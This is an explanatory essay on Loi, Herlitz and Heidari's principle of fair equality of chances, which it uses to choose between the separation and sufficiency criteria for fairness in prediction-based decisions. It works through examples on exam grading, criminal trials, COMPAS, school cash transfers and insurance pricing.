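# Fair equality of chances: Loi, Herlitz and Heidari on fairness in prediction-based decisions

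## Two fairness criteria that conflict, and the paper's question

In *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) propose a principle for judging decisions that rest on fallible predictions. The principle, fair equality of chances, requires that people with equal moral claims to a benefit have equal average prospects of getting it, whichever socially important group they belong to.

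Many decisions depend on predictions. A bank lends to the people it expects to repay, and a judge releases the defendants who seem unlikely to be arrested again. Some of these predictions will be wrong, whether a person or a computer makes them, and the errors may fall more heavily on one group than on another. Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical criteria for judging when that is unfair, but some of the best known can't all be met at once. The philosophers Michele Loi and Anders Herlitz and the computer scientist Hoda Heidari want moral reasons for choosing among these criteria.

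The first draft of the paper appeared on SSRN, an online archive for working papers, in September 2019, under the title *A philosophical theory of fairness for prediction-based decisions*. A version at the 2020 Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness used the example of an imaginary predictor of drunk driving among Christians and Muslims. A conference poster, *Fair equality of chances*, followed in 2021. *Economics and Philosophy* received the manuscript in April 2022, accepted it in August 2023, and published it online that November and in print in 2024.

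The principle seems to have narrowed between the 2020 abstract and the published version. In the abstract, it requires equal prospects irrespective of people's "morally irrelevant traits", which would seem to include birthdays as well as race. The published version applies it only to socially salient groups, such as those based on race or gender, where perceived membership shapes social interactions across many contexts.

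### The exam

The paper introduces the conflict with the example of an exam taken by 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students. Each student's work deserves either an A or a B, and this deserved grade is the true label (Y), which is what gets predicted. An algorithm about as fallible as a human teacher recommends a grade, and the teacher follows the recommendation. The grade the teacher gives is the decision (D). Predicting and deciding are separate steps in principle, but Loi and colleagues treat them as matching, since on their view only the decision can be fair or unfair. They also suppose that an independent and perfectly accurate test shows what grade each student deserved, though such a test is seldom available in real cases.

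| Buddhist students | Deserve an A | Deserve a B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Graded B | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Total | 102 | 201 | 303 |

| Muslim students | Deserve an A | Deserve a B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded A | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Graded B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 201 | 102 | 303 |

The two groups differ in their base rate, the share of a group that has a given true label. About 34% of the Buddhists wrote A papers, compared with 66% of the Muslims.

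The tables show no unfairness when read row by row. Of the 3 Buddhists with an A, 2 deserve it, as do 200 of the 300 Muslims with an A. Of the 300 Buddhists with a B, 200 deserve it, as do 2 of the 3 Muslims with a B. These shares, called predictive values, are all 2/3, so an employer learns as much from a Buddhist student's grade as from a Muslim student's.

The columns look very different. Only 2 of the 102 Buddhists who deserve an A get one (2%), compared with 200 of the 201 Muslims who deserve one. Undeserved As are just as uneven, going to 1 of the 201 Buddhists with a B paper and 100 of the 102 Muslims with one.

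Each way of reading the tables corresponds to a fairness criterion. Sufficiency holds when, among people who get the same decision, each true label is equally likely in every group. With G for the group, that means

P(Y = y | D = d, G = g) = P(Y = y | D = d, G = g′)

for every label y, every decision d and every pair of groups g and g′. Separation turns this around. It holds when, among people with the same true label, each decision is equally likely in every group:

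P(D = d | Y = y, G = g) = P(D = d | Y = y, G = g′).

When there are two labels and two decisions, sufficiency means equal predictive values across groups, and separation means equal error rates. The exam grader satisfies sufficiency but violates separation about as badly as possible.

In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) include a third basic criterion, independence, which requires that every group receive the same share of favourable decisions. The grader fails this criterion too, since 99% of the Muslims and 1% of the Buddhists get an A. Loi and colleagues work only with the other two criteria.

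In this extreme example, a teacher who gave every Muslim an A and every Buddhist a B without reading any papers would get 402 of the 606 grades right, and the algorithm gets 404. So a rule can satisfy sufficiency perfectly and still come very close to sorting people by religion.

Loi and colleagues adapted the example from the philosopher Robert Long's *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), which compares two discussion sections of one course, with 30 students each. Twenty students in Section 1 and ten in Section 2 deserve an A. A grader whose Bs are right 80% of the time in both sections gives an undeserved B to 2 of the 20 deserving students in Section 1 (10%) and to 4 of the 10 in Section 2 (40%). Long argues that this gap is not unfair. Loi and colleagues call their version a minimal variation, but it differs in two ways that matter. First, Long's figures equalise only the reliability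 of a B. The grader's As are right 90% of the time in Section 1 and 60% in Section 2, so full sufficiency fails. Second, religion is a socially salient group, while a discussion section has little effect on most people's lives.

### The trial

The conflict also occurs in the other direction. In *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice*, Cangiotti and Loi (2022) imagine a criminal court that tries 6,000 men, of whom 2,000 are guilty, and 4,000 women, of whom 500 are guilty. The court has the same error rates for both sexes, convicting 3/4 of the guilty and 1/10 of the innocent in each group.

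| | Guilty and convicted | Innocent and convicted | All convicted | Share of convicted who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,500 | 400 | 1,900 | 79% |
| Women | 375 | 350 | 725 | 52% |

(The paper gives the population as 12,000 and at one point swaps the two conviction rates, but its group counts add up to 10,000 and its conviction figures for men fit the rates above.)

Separation holds exactly. Innocent women and innocent men are equally likely to be convicted, and guilty women and guilty men are equally likely to be acquitted. But sufficiency fails for both verdicts. Only slightly more than half of the convicted women are guilty, compared with nearly four in five of the convicted men, and 96% of the acquitted women are innocent, compared with 88% of the acquitted men.

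The court could try to fix this by convicting fewer innocent women. Suppose it still convicted 3/4 of the guilty women but made its convictions of women as reliable as its convictions of men. It would then wrongly convict only 100 of the 3,500 innocent women, about 3%, while still convicting 10% of innocent men. Guilty verdicts would satisfy sufficiency, but the court would violate separation, and innocent men would now be the ones with a grievance.

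### Why the criteria collide

The cause is the difference in base rates. Before any verdict, the odds that a male defendant is guilty are 2,000 to 4,000, or 1 to 2. For a female defendant they are 1 to 7. The court is 7.5 times as likely to convict a guilty defendant as an innocent one (3/4 divided by 1/10), so a conviction multiplies the odds of guilt by 7.5. The odds become 1,500 to 400, or 3.75 to 1, for convicted men and 375 to 350, or about 1.07 to 1, for convicted women. Because the error rates are equal, the multiplier is the same for both groups, so their odds remain unequal after conviction.

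In general, let p be a group's base rate of guilt, t the share of the guilty whom the court convicts, and f the share of the innocent whom it convicts. The share of convicted people who are guilty is then

tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

Barocas and colleagues use this formula to prove the conflict. If separation holds, t and f are the same in every group, and only p can vary. Where p is the same as well, the predictive values agree automatically and both criteria hold. Where p differs, a common multiplier can level the groups only if it is infinite or zero. For convictions the multiplier is t/f, which becomes infinite when f is 0, that is, when the court never convicts an innocent person. For acquittals it is (1 − t)/(1 − f), which becomes zero when t is 1 and no guilty person goes free. Sufficiency covers both verdicts, so the court has to be perfect. (A court that got every single verdict backwards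 would pass too, which is a reminder that the criteria measure equality between groups and say nothing about whether anyone gets what they deserve.)

The same arithmetic applies to the exam. For an A to indicate the same probability that a paper deserves one in both groups, it has to be much stronger evidence in the group where fewer papers deserve an A. An A multiplies the odds that a paper deserves one by about 3.9 if the student is Buddhist and by 1.01 if the student is Muslim. A Muslim student's A therefore adds almost no information beyond the student's religion.

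Chouldechova, and separately Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, brought the result into the debate about algorithms in 2016. Long points to a 1976 article on test bias in which Hunter and Schmidt had already noticed that the two kinds of definition almost always conflict.

There are some exceptions, though they don't help the teacher or the court. *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* (Benger and Ligett, 2025) shows that both criteria can hold with unequal base rates and imperfect prediction if the true label has more than two values. In its example, the label amounts to the exact sequence of three coin flips. One group flips a fair coin, and the other flips a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time. The predictor reports only the number of heads. Separation holds because the sequence determines that number regardless of group. Sufficiency holds because, with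 either coin, all sequences with the same number of heads are equally likely. The prediction is imperfect because a report of one head leaves three possible sequences. This kind of exception is not possible with binary labels.

Benger and Ligett also show that if the data reveal a person's group, a designer can trade off the two violations continuously, accepting somewhat more of one for less of the other. Someone still has to decide which violation matters more.

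Barocas and colleagues explain that ordinary machine learning, by training a system to predict the true label accurately, tends to produce approximate sufficiency even when the designer doesn't aim for it, provided the system can detect group membership from its data. When base rates differ between groups, the resulting error rates are usually unequal. A designer who wants separation has to impose it, and generally loses some accuracy by doing so.

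The best-known real example of this conflict is the dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to be rearrested. Some American judges consult it when they decide on bail. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its record in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had put 805 of 1,795 black defendants (44.9%) in the range that ProPublica counted as higher risk, against 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23.5%). The program's makers answered this complaint about separation by saying that any given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both races, which is close to sufficiency.

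Long explains that both sides could be right about the figures, because the base rate of rearrest was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. Long treats the unequal error rates as a necessary result of that difference, but the proof above doesn't quite show this. Barocas and colleagues note that the proof applies when both criteria concern the same yes-or-no decision, whereas the makers were talking about a ten-point score and ProPublica about a two-way split of it. One would still normally expect a conflict in such a case.

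### The question

A Buddhist student whose paper deserved an A can complain that Buddhists with such papers had a one-in-fifty chance of getting the grade, while a Muslim student with an equally good paper was almost certain to get it. A convicted woman can complain that the court's guilty verdicts are much less reliable for women than for men. Both sound like complaints about fairness, but no yes-or-no rule can avoid both when base rates differ between groups and the predictor is imperfect.

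Loi and colleagues take both criteria to be relevant at first sight and argue that the facts of the case decide between them. They therefore neither conclude that prediction-based decisions are always unfair to somebody nor dismiss one criterion as a confusion. The deciding facts are partly moral (what justifies unequal outcomes) and partly what they call prudential (what benefits or harms the people involved). They argue that violating sufficiency is unfair under one set of moral and prudential conditions, and violating separation is unfair under another. They also accept that most real cases may meet neither set, so that neither criterion would settle whether a decision is fair.

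Their paper opens with a dream in which the pianist Thelonious Monk told his future biographer, "you are making the wrong mistakes". An imperfect grader or court will inevitably make mistakes. Loi and colleagues ask which mistakes are the wrong ones, and so when it is unfair to violate each of the two fairness criteria.

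## The principle of fair equality of chances and what it assumes

Loi and colleagues start from the political philosopher John Rawls's distinction between three kinds of procedure. A perfect procedure reliably produces the right result, judged by a standard that doesn't depend on the procedure. For example, two people who want equal shares of a cake can let one cut and the other choose. A criminal trial is an imperfect procedure. It also has an independent standard, since it ought to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but no set of legal rules guarantees that result. A pure procedure has no independent standard. Whoever wins a fair election is the right winner, because justice didn't require a victory for either party beforehand.

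Fair equality of chances (FEC) applies only to imperfect procedures, which sometimes fail to produce a just result even though we can say in advance what that result would be. Trials are imperfect in this way, and so are decisions based on fallible predictions.

The principle depends on a distinction between "just", which Loi and colleagues use for outcomes, and "fair", which they use for procedures. An outcome is unjust whenever people with equal moral claims receive unequal benefits. If "unfair" meant the same thing, every imperfect procedure would be unfair by definition, and we couldn't use the word to distinguish a court that occasionally convicts an innocent person from one whose wrongful convictions fall mostly on members of one race. In their 2021 poster, Loi and colleagues call fair equality of chances a "second-order theory", because it starts from a given account of just outcomes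 and specifies how a procedure can fall short of them and still be fair.

### Justifier, advantage, group and luck

The justifier (J) is whatever morally justifies unequal outcomes in a given case. In a trial it is guilt or innocence, for welfare assistance it may be need, and for a prize it may be merit. The paper also calls it desert*, with an asterisk because the term is a placeholder for need and responsibility as well as desert in the ordinary sense. Two people with the same value of J have equally strong claims.

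The advantage (U) is the benefit or harm whose distribution is in question. In the exam with Buddhist and Muslim students, an A might count as 1 and a B as 0.5. U can stand for well-being, resources or what a person is able to do, depending on what the theory of just outcomes is about. It excludes benefits that the theory doesn't cover. For example, if a student wins a bet by getting an A, nobody would count the winnings when judging the grader.

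The group (G) is a socially salient group, such as a race or gender, provided that membership isn't itself part of the justifier. Luck* is everything else that affects U and isn't explained by J. An innocent defendant may go free, for example, because of the day of the trial. The formula has no symbol for luck*, but it is meant to keep luck* neutral between groups.

An imperfect procedure satisfies FEC if and only if, for every value j of the justifier and all groups g and g′,

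E(U | g, j) = E(U | g′, j).

E is the expected value, or average. The average advantage may vary with J, so an innocent defendant can have a much better chance of acquittal than a guilty one. But among people with the same J, the average must be the same for every group.

If the deserved grade is the justifier J in the exam, the grader fails FEC at both values of J. Among students who deserve an A, the average advantage is 0.51 for Buddhists and 0.998 for Muslims. Among students who deserve a B, it is 0.50 for Buddhists and 0.99 for Muslims.

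Loi and colleagues give two simpler cases that violate FEC. In one, a court convicts 30% of innocent Black men and 20% of innocent white men. In the other, a welfare programme helps 80% of needy boys and 70% of needy girls. It wouldn't violate FEC if more boys than girls received help because more boys were in need, since FEC only compares needy boys with needy girls, and boys who aren't in need with girls who aren't.

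### Where the formula came from

The idea of neutral luck comes from economics. Lefranc, Pistolesi and Trannoy (2009), in *Equality of opportunity and luck*, studied how French incomes between 1979 and 2000 varied with social background, measured by the father's occupation. The economist John Roemer had earlier divided the causes of people's incomes into circumstances, which don't justify inequality, and effort, which does. Anything circumstances didn't explain counted as effort, including lucky breaks.

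Lefranc and colleagues added luck as a third factor. One of their examples is looking for a job. Equality of opportunity would probably require luck in the search to be unrelated to ethnicity, but it might not require everyone to be equally lucky. Their strong criterion is that, for any level of effort e and any circumstances c and c′,

F(y | c, e) = F(y | c′, e),

where F is the distribution of the outcome y, such as income.

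FEC has the same structure, with the justifier in place of effort and the group in place of circumstances. But Loi and colleagues changed the moral status of luck. For Lefranc and colleagues, neutral luck is a legitimate source of inequality, and a just society needn't correct for it. Under FEC, an innocent person convicted through bad luck has suffered an injustice, even if the procedure is fair because such luck falls equally on every group. The older view would be hard to apply to courts, because it would imply that these convictions were legitimate.

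There is another difference, which Loi and colleagues don't discuss. The formula in the body of their paper compares averages, while the one in their technical appendix compares whole distributions, as Lefranc and colleagues do. It requires that, for every level of advantage u,

P(U ≤ u | G = g, J = j) = P(U ≤ u | G = g′, J = j).

When U has only two possible values, the two versions are equivalent, because the average determines how many people get each value. With three values, a policy can satisfy one version and violate the other. Suppose a city gives every needy girl €500, but gives half of the needy boys €1,000 and the other half nothing. If U is the amount of money, the average is €500 for both sexes, so the city satisfies the formula in the body of the paper. But it violates the formula in the appendix, because half of the needy boys and none of the needy girls get nothing.

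A risk-averse person would rather be a needy girl than a needy boy in this city. Lefranc and colleagues would therefore find inequality of opportunity here even under a weakened version of their criterion, which is violated whenever every risk-averse person would prefer one group's prospects. One could defend averages by having U measure what the money is worth to the child, so that €1,000 counts for less than twice as much as €500. The averages would then differ too, but one could choose other sums that make them equal again. The proofs in the appendix cover only yes-or-no cases and hold whether one compares averages or whole distributions. For loan sizes or prison sentences, one has to choose, and comparing whole distributions seems safer.

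Heidari and Loi had already worked on a narrower version of the idea. In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) separated the features for which a person is morally accountable from the rest. In their example of an algorithm that sets salaries, an employee's education and experience determine the salary, d, that the employee should get. The employee's actual salary is a, and the difference a − d is the advantage that results from the algorithm's errors. People with the same d should have the same prospects of that advantage, whatever their race or gender.

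Heidari and colleagues used two conceptions of equal opportunity to account for the statistical criteria. Suppose Alice and Bob each have five years of education, while Anna has three and Ben has seven. On the conception they trace to Rawls, Alice and Bob should have equal prospects. On the one they take from Roemer, prospects should depend on a person's rank within their own gender, so Alice should have the same prospects as Ben, because each ranks first.

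FEC replaces the two conceptions with one formula and allows justifiers other than accountability. On a need-based view, for example, a hungry child has a stronger claim to a meal than a well-fed one, even though the hungry child isn't accountable for being hungry. FEC also drops the subtraction of d, which doesn't change the gap between groups because the same amount would be subtracted for everyone with the same d.

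### What the principle takes for granted

Applying FEC requires a theory of just outcomes. People who think scholarships should go to the most able students would use different justifiers from people who think they should go to the poorest, and the two groups could reach opposite verdicts on the same scheme without either misusing the principle. Loi and colleagues accept that a verdict is only as good as the theory behind it. They don't see this as a gap, because an imperfect procedure is meant to produce some result, and judging how it falls short requires knowing what that result is.

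The principle also assumes that variables can represent claims, advantages and group membership. Loi and colleagues admit that this may be a gross approximation of the moral facts, but say that some such approximation is hard to avoid when making moral sense of statistical criteria. Someone who rejects all such approximations would also have trouble using separation or sufficiency.

FEC is necessary but not sufficient for fairness, so a procedure that satisfies it may still be unfair for some other reason. For example, a court might have equal error rates for every group and still refuse to let defendants speak. Loi and colleagues leave room for such complaints, since people may value some features of a procedure, such as equal participation, whatever results it produces.

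A court that decided every case by tossing a coin would satisfy FEC for any choice of groups, because all innocent defendants would have the same chance of acquittal, and so would all guilty ones. Yet half of its verdicts would be wrong. The table compares this court with the imaginary court that tried 6,000 men and 4,000 women, and with the altered version of that court that wrongly convicted fewer women.

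| | Innocent men convicted | Innocent women convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Wrong verdicts | FEC for men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 2,000 (50%) | 1,750 (50%) | 1,250 (50%) | 5,000 | Passes |
| Original court | 400 (10%) | 350 (10%) | 625 (25%) | 1,375 | Passes |
| Altered court | 400 (10%) | 100 (3%) | 625 (25%) | 1,125 | Fails |

The altered court is the most just of the three but the only unfair one. This result is hard to accept because the altered court saves 250 innocent women from conviction without making any man worse off. Loi and colleagues expect some conflict of this kind. They say that a procedure can minimise injustice and still be unfair, and that fairness may not be the only thing that matters. They also suggest exploring a version of FEC that would maximise the advantage of the worst-off group among people with equal claims. Under that version,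 the altered court would be no worse than the original for innocent defendants, because the worst-off group, innocent men, has a 90% chance of acquittal in both.

### Why only socially salient groups count

If need is the only thing that justifies help, then being born on the 3rd of the month is just as irrelevant as being a woman. A procedure may still favour people with certain birthdays, for instance because birth dates happen to correlate with an indicator it uses. Loi and colleagues think this can be fair as long as it doesn't advantage any socially salient group.

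Cangiotti and Loi show why some restriction of this sort is necessary. They drop it, so that any feature other than the justifier can define a group, and a group can even consist of one person. They then prove that every imperfect procedure is unfair to some group if it is deterministic and doesn't simply treat everyone alike. (They set aside a court that gets every verdict backwards, which would pass.)

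In a deterministic procedure, the facts before the decision determine the decision. Let X stand for the facts that lead to acquittal. X includes the evidence, but also things that nobody intended to matter, such as the defendant's tone of voice or whether the judge is hungry. One of the paper's examples is a court that counts the characters in the two lawyers' written statements and convicts the defendant if the total is prime. Whatever the rule is, a defendant is acquitted if and only if X holds for them.

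Now suppose that the court convicts some innocent people and acquits others. X must hold for the innocent people it acquits and not for those it convicts. The first group is certain of acquittal and the second has no chance of it, although they have equal claims. X can't be innocence, because some innocent people lack it. It is therefore morally arbitrary, and innocent people without it are worse off than those with it. The 750 innocent people whom the original court convicts would lack X. If a court never convicts the innocent but acquits some of the guilty, the same argument applies among the guilty.

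The proof does not apply to a perfect court, or to one that convicts everyone or acquits everyone, because people with equal claims get the same verdict. It also does not apply to a court that decides by coin toss, since no fact before the toss determines the verdict. But Cangiotti and Loi point out in a footnote that the coin toss is deterministic too if the starting facts include all the physical causes that make the coin land as it does.

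One might object that X isn't arbitrary, because any reasonable court would treat it as imperfect evidence of innocence. Cangiotti and Loi reply that sex can be evidence too. The men in their example are guilty more often than the women, but most people would still think it unfair to convict defendants for being men. So a correlation with guilt isn't enough to make a criterion acceptable, and one needs another way to distinguish sex from ordinary evidence.

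The members of the group in the proof need only have in common that the facts of their cases lead to conviction. The group is artificial, so it would be strange to conclude that every court is troublingly unfair. But the proof does show that a theory of just outcomes can't determine by itself which groups matter. Cangiotti and Loi think we can either give up on group fairness and simply minimise injustice, or find a separate theory of which groups count. They prefer the second option, and FEC uses social salience to decide which groups count. This may be why the published principle is narrower than the 2020 abstract.

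The restriction works best when the groups are few and large. Loi and colleagues allow for intersectional groups, such as white men, when the combination is socially salient, but they concede that this is barely the start of a method. Each added trait makes the groups smaller, and the problem returns in a group of one, because a deterministic procedure makes its only member certain either to receive the benefit or to miss out.

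### The argument for the principle

Loi and colleagues first appeal to the intuition that it is unfair, at least if nothing outweighs it, for a court to convict 30% of innocent Black men and only 20% of innocent white men. They think most people will share this intuition, and will keep it after learning that race isn't the cause, as long as the real cause is reliably correlated with race. For example, a grader might judge young students' papers less accurately, and one religious group might have more young members. If the link between age and religion is a lasting feature of the society, the resulting inequality still counts against the grader. They also suggest that undeserved inequality seems more unfair when it is between such groups than when the same amount is scattered across the population.

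Their second argument appeals to reflective equilibrium, Rawls's term for adjusting principles and judgements about particular cases until they support each other. FEC gains support if it explains why separation seems right in some cases and sufficiency in others, and if its implications for those cases are plausible.

Neither argument explains why inequality between groups matters in itself, and Loi and colleagues say they aren't trying to provide a foundation for that view. The definition of salience could support a different claim, that group inequality matters because of what it does to individuals. Membership of a salient group affects how people treat someone in many settings, so a disadvantage in court may add to others at school and at work, while a disadvantage for people born on even dates probably won't. But this claim wouldn't satisfy critics who deny that a procedure can wrong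 a group without wronging any of its members.

The intuitive cases also support only part of the principle. Both compare people who are alike in the fact to be predicted (innocent men with innocent men, needy children with needy children), which is the comparison that separation requires. Neither gives any direct reason to think that violating sufficiency is unfair, so the sufficiency half of the theory has to rely on the argument from reflective equilibrium.

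## How the principle selects a fairness criterion

FEC leaves open what counts as the advantage and the justifier. Once someone specifies both, the principle can become a familiar statistical criterion, as Loi and colleagues prove for two cases.

Suppose that the true label justifies unequal outcomes, and that the decision is what benefits or harms people. Then J = Y and U = D. The appendix version of FEC requires P(U ≤ u | G = g, J = j) to be the same for every group, so substitution gives

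P(D ≤ d | G = g, Y = y) = P(D ≤ d | G = g′, Y = y).

When D is either 0 or 1, this equality always holds for d = 1, because both sides equal 1. For d = 0, it is equivalent to separation, because it means that people with the same true label are equally likely to get the negative decision in every group, and therefore equally likely to get the positive one.

Now swap the roles, so that J = D and U = Y. The same substitution gives

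P(Y ≤ y | G = g, D = d) = P(Y ≤ y | G = g′, D = d).

With two labels, this amounts to sufficiency by the same reasoning. (The appendix misprints these conditions as "U = Y and U = Ŷ". The second U should be J, and Ŷ is the prediction, which the paper equates with the decision.)

### The exam again

This choice makes a large difference in the exam example. An A again counts as 1 and a B as 0.5, now both for the grade a student deserves and for the grade the student receives.

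| Justifier | Advantage | Students compared | Buddhist average | Muslim average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved grade | Grade received | Deserve an A | 0.51 | 0.998 |
| Deserved grade | Grade received | Deserve a B | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Grade received | Deserved grade | Received an A | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Grade received | Deserved grade | Received a B | 0.67 | 0.67 |

As before, the grader fails FEC if the justifier is the deserved grade, but passes perfectly if the justifier is the grade received. Other values for an A and a B would change the size of the gaps in the first two rows, but the gaps would disappear only if the two grades were worth the same.

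The passing result, though, rests on the strange moral view that having written a good paper is the benefit and the teacher's grade is what entitles the student to it. But teachers don't hand out good papers, and a grade can't create the merit it is supposed to reward. On this view, a student who wrote an A paper and got a B would even count as lucky, because the student has the full benefit with a weaker claim to it. An employer may want an A to be equally reliable for both religions, but FEC concerns what happens to the students. So the deserved grade is the better justifier here, and the grader is unfair.

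### Are the conditions necessary?

In the body of their paper, Loi and colleagues say that decisions satisfying separation satisfy FEC "if and only if" the advantage is the decision, the justifier is the true label, and the groups are the same. They make a parallel claim about sufficiency. In the appendix, they prove only that these conditions are enough. They used just "if" in their 2021 poster, which is more accurate.

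A bank loan shows why "only if" is wrong. In an example from Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, a loan is worth 10 to someone who repays it and −5 to someone who defaults. A refusal is worth −1 to someone who would have repaid and 0 to someone who wouldn't. The advantage therefore depends on both the decision and the true label. Write u(d, y) for its value. Among people with the same true label y, the average advantage in group g is

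E(U | g, y) = u(0, y) + [u(1, y) − u(0, y)] × P(D = 1 | g, y).

For people who would repay, this is −1 plus 11 times their chance of a loan. For people who would default, it is −5 times that chance. Only the chance of a loan can differ between groups, and separation makes it equal. So separation still guarantees FEC even though U isn't the same as D.

In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023) prove the general result that FEC is equivalent to separation when the true label is the justifier, provided that the decision makes some difference to people with each true label and the values are the same for every group. Under the corresponding conditions, FEC is equivalent to sufficiency if the decision is the justifier.

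This makes the theory more useful than Loi and colleagues suggest when they call the cases that support either criterion "highly special". The advantage doesn't have to be identical to the decision or the true label, so the choice of criterion depends mostly on the justifier. But a given outcome does have to be worth the same to each group. If a repaid loan were worth 10 to a man and 8 to a woman, equal chances of a loan would give men and women unequal average advantages. Loi and colleagues are right that neither criterion guarantees FEC in such cases.

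### Cash for children who may leave school

To apply FEC, Loi and colleagues first say what a just outcome would be, then work out U and J from that, and finally identify the socially salient groups.

In their first case, a city uses a statistical model to decide which children should get cash to help them stay in school. They assume that a just outcome gives the money to all and only the children who would otherwise leave before finishing secondary school. The advantage is the cash, which they take to be equally valuable to every child, so U = D. Only the fact that a child would leave justifies getting it, so J = Y. Whether the city can observe Y without bias is a separate problem. The relevant groups are races. FEC then requires separation, which means that children who would leave must have the same chance of getting the money whatever their race. Children who would stay without it must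 also have the same chance across races of getting it by mistake.

Separation has an awkward side effect here. Suppose 400 of 1,000 Black children and 200 of 1,000 white children would leave school. In each group, the city gives cash to 80% of the children who would leave and 10% of those who would stay.

| | Leavers helped | Others helped | Share of recipients who would leave | Share of refused children who would leave |
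|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 320 | 60 | 84% | 13% |
| White children | 160 | 80 | 67% | 5% |

A third of the white recipients didn't need the money, compared with a sixth of the Black recipients, and the refused Black children are more than twice as likely to leave school as the refused white children. Loi and colleagues admit that this may seem to favour white children and that their recommendation is somewhat counterintuitive. But they argue that violating either criterion is always counterintuitive to some extent, so the best one can do is give a moral argument for accepting one violation rather than the other.

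In this case the argument seems good. The city missed 80 Black leavers and 40 white ones because there were twice as many Black leavers, and each leaver had the same one-in-five chance of being missed.

### Advice on whether to race

The second case is meant to support sufficiency. A company lets amateurs drive a Formula 1 car in a race. It collects data on each client during ten hours of solo driving, predicts the client's risk of a fatal crash, and recommends racing only to clients likely enough to survive.

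Loi and colleagues assume that clients who get the recommendation deserve to survive, and that clients whom the company warns against racing have no comparable claim. They base this loosely on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that people who ignore an adequate warning can lose their complaint against officials who took every precaution. The only advantage that counts is survival, so U = Y, and the recommendation determines the strength of a client's claim, so J = D. FEC then requires sufficiency, which means that clients who get the recommendation must have the same chance of survival in every group, and that the same must hold among clients who race despite a warning.

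Loi and colleagues call this choice of moral theory ad hoc and say it only illustrates how FEC could support sufficiency. The choice also fits awkwardly with their definition of the justifier, which is supposed to be independent of the procedure, because here the procedure produces the justifier. They could reply that the rule connecting warnings to claims exists before the company warns anyone.

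They also worry that counting the enjoyment of the race might have led to a different criterion. The result from Baumann and colleagues shows that FEC still requires sufficiency if the enjoyment depends only on the recommendation and on whether the driver survives, and is the same for every group.

The case is most persuasive for clients who are told "you can race". If that advice meant a 1 in 10,000 risk of death for men and a 1 in 1,000 risk for women, women could fairly complain about it without relying on any theory about people who ignore warnings. This suggests that sufficiency may suit advice in general. Loi and colleagues cite an earlier argument by Loi and Christoph Heitz that a film recommendation score avoids wrongful discrimination between two genders only if a given score is equally reliable for both.

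### Insurance

Insurance is a stronger case for sufficiency. Baumann and Loi (2023), in *Fairness and Risk*, argue that people who pay the same premium should have the same expected claims, regardless of group. The premium is the decision, and it is also the justifier, because people who pay more deserve more cover. The advantage is the insurer's expected payout.

Suppose men and women each pay $800 a year, but the men's expected claims are twice the women's. Baumann and Loi compare the insurer to a baker who sells men twice as much bread as women for the same money. This is much easier to accept than the racing case, because the clients gave something up in return for the advantage.

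Loi, Herlitz and Heidari reject separation for insurance because it would compare the premiums of people who turned out to have the same claims. People buy insurance to share the cost of bad luck, so whether someone has an accident this year shouldn't determine this year's premium. They also reject equal average premiums when groups differ in average risk, since low-risk people would then have to subsidise high-risk people. Their argument covers only private insurance in which nobody expects such a subsidy, so it wouldn't settle how a country should fund health care.

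This argument doesn't fit FEC easily. In a footnote, Baumann and Loi describe the client's risk as the justifier and the premium as the advantage (or rather disadvantage). People with the same risk should then pay the same average premium in every group. When predictions are imperfect, this can conflict with the requirement that people who pay the same premium have the same expected claims in every group. Baumann and Loi prefer the second requirement, partly because an insurer knows what everyone paid but nobody can observe an individual's true risk. This is a good practical reason, but it doesn't show that the premium is the morally correct justifier.

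Baumann and Loi tested the criterion on French motor insurance, using 678,013 policies. They set hypothetical premiums with a standard statistical model that left out the car's age. Among people with similar premiums, those with cars less than ten years old were at a systematic disadvantage. Adding the car's age to the model removed this disadvantage and slightly improved the predictions. Leaving group membership out of a model can therefore make its decisions less fair by this standard. Groups defined by car age aren't socially salient, so the example demonstrates the measurement rather than a real injustice, and Baumann and Loi warn that the remedy may not work with other data.

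Claims can take many values, so the choice between comparing averages and comparing whole distributions matters here. Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin (2026), in *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*, adopt the comparison of averages and point out that it is weaker than full sufficiency. They then add that the average claim in each group must equal the premium:

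E(Y | premium = p, group = s) = p.

This prevents an insurer from passing the test by overcharging every group equally. Denuit and colleagues also note that such a premium generally has to depend on group membership, which some laws forbid, as European Union law does for gender.

### More criteria from the same principle

Baumann and Heitz (2022), in *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*, show that FEC can support more than the two criteria Loi and colleagues discuss. If everyone has an equal claim to a favourable decision, there is no justifier to hold fixed, and FEC requires equal selection rates. If the justifier is some other legitimate feature, such as a relevant qualification, FEC requires conditional statistical parity, which means equal selection rates among people who share that feature.

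They also change the principle so that it can ignore some values of the justifier. A bank might think that only people who would repay deserve a loan, and that unequal chances among people who would default aren't a fairness issue. FEC then applies only to the people who would repay.

| Advantage | Justifier | Whose prospects count | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | None | Everyone | Equal selection rates |
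| Decision | Legitimate feature | Everyone | Conditional statistical parity |
| Decision | True label | Everyone | Separation |
| Decision | True label | People with Y = 1 | Equal true positive rates |
| Decision | True label | People with Y = 0 | Equal false positive rates |
| True label | Decision | Everyone | Sufficiency |
| True label | Decision | People with D = 1 | Equal reliability of positive decisions |
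| True label | Decision | People with D = 0 | Equal reliability of negative decisions |

Ignoring a value makes the test easier to pass, so it needs a moral defence. Baumann and Heitz concede that a loan can harm someone who can't repay it, and that fairness might require distributing that harm equally. If so, the bank can't ignore the defaulters.

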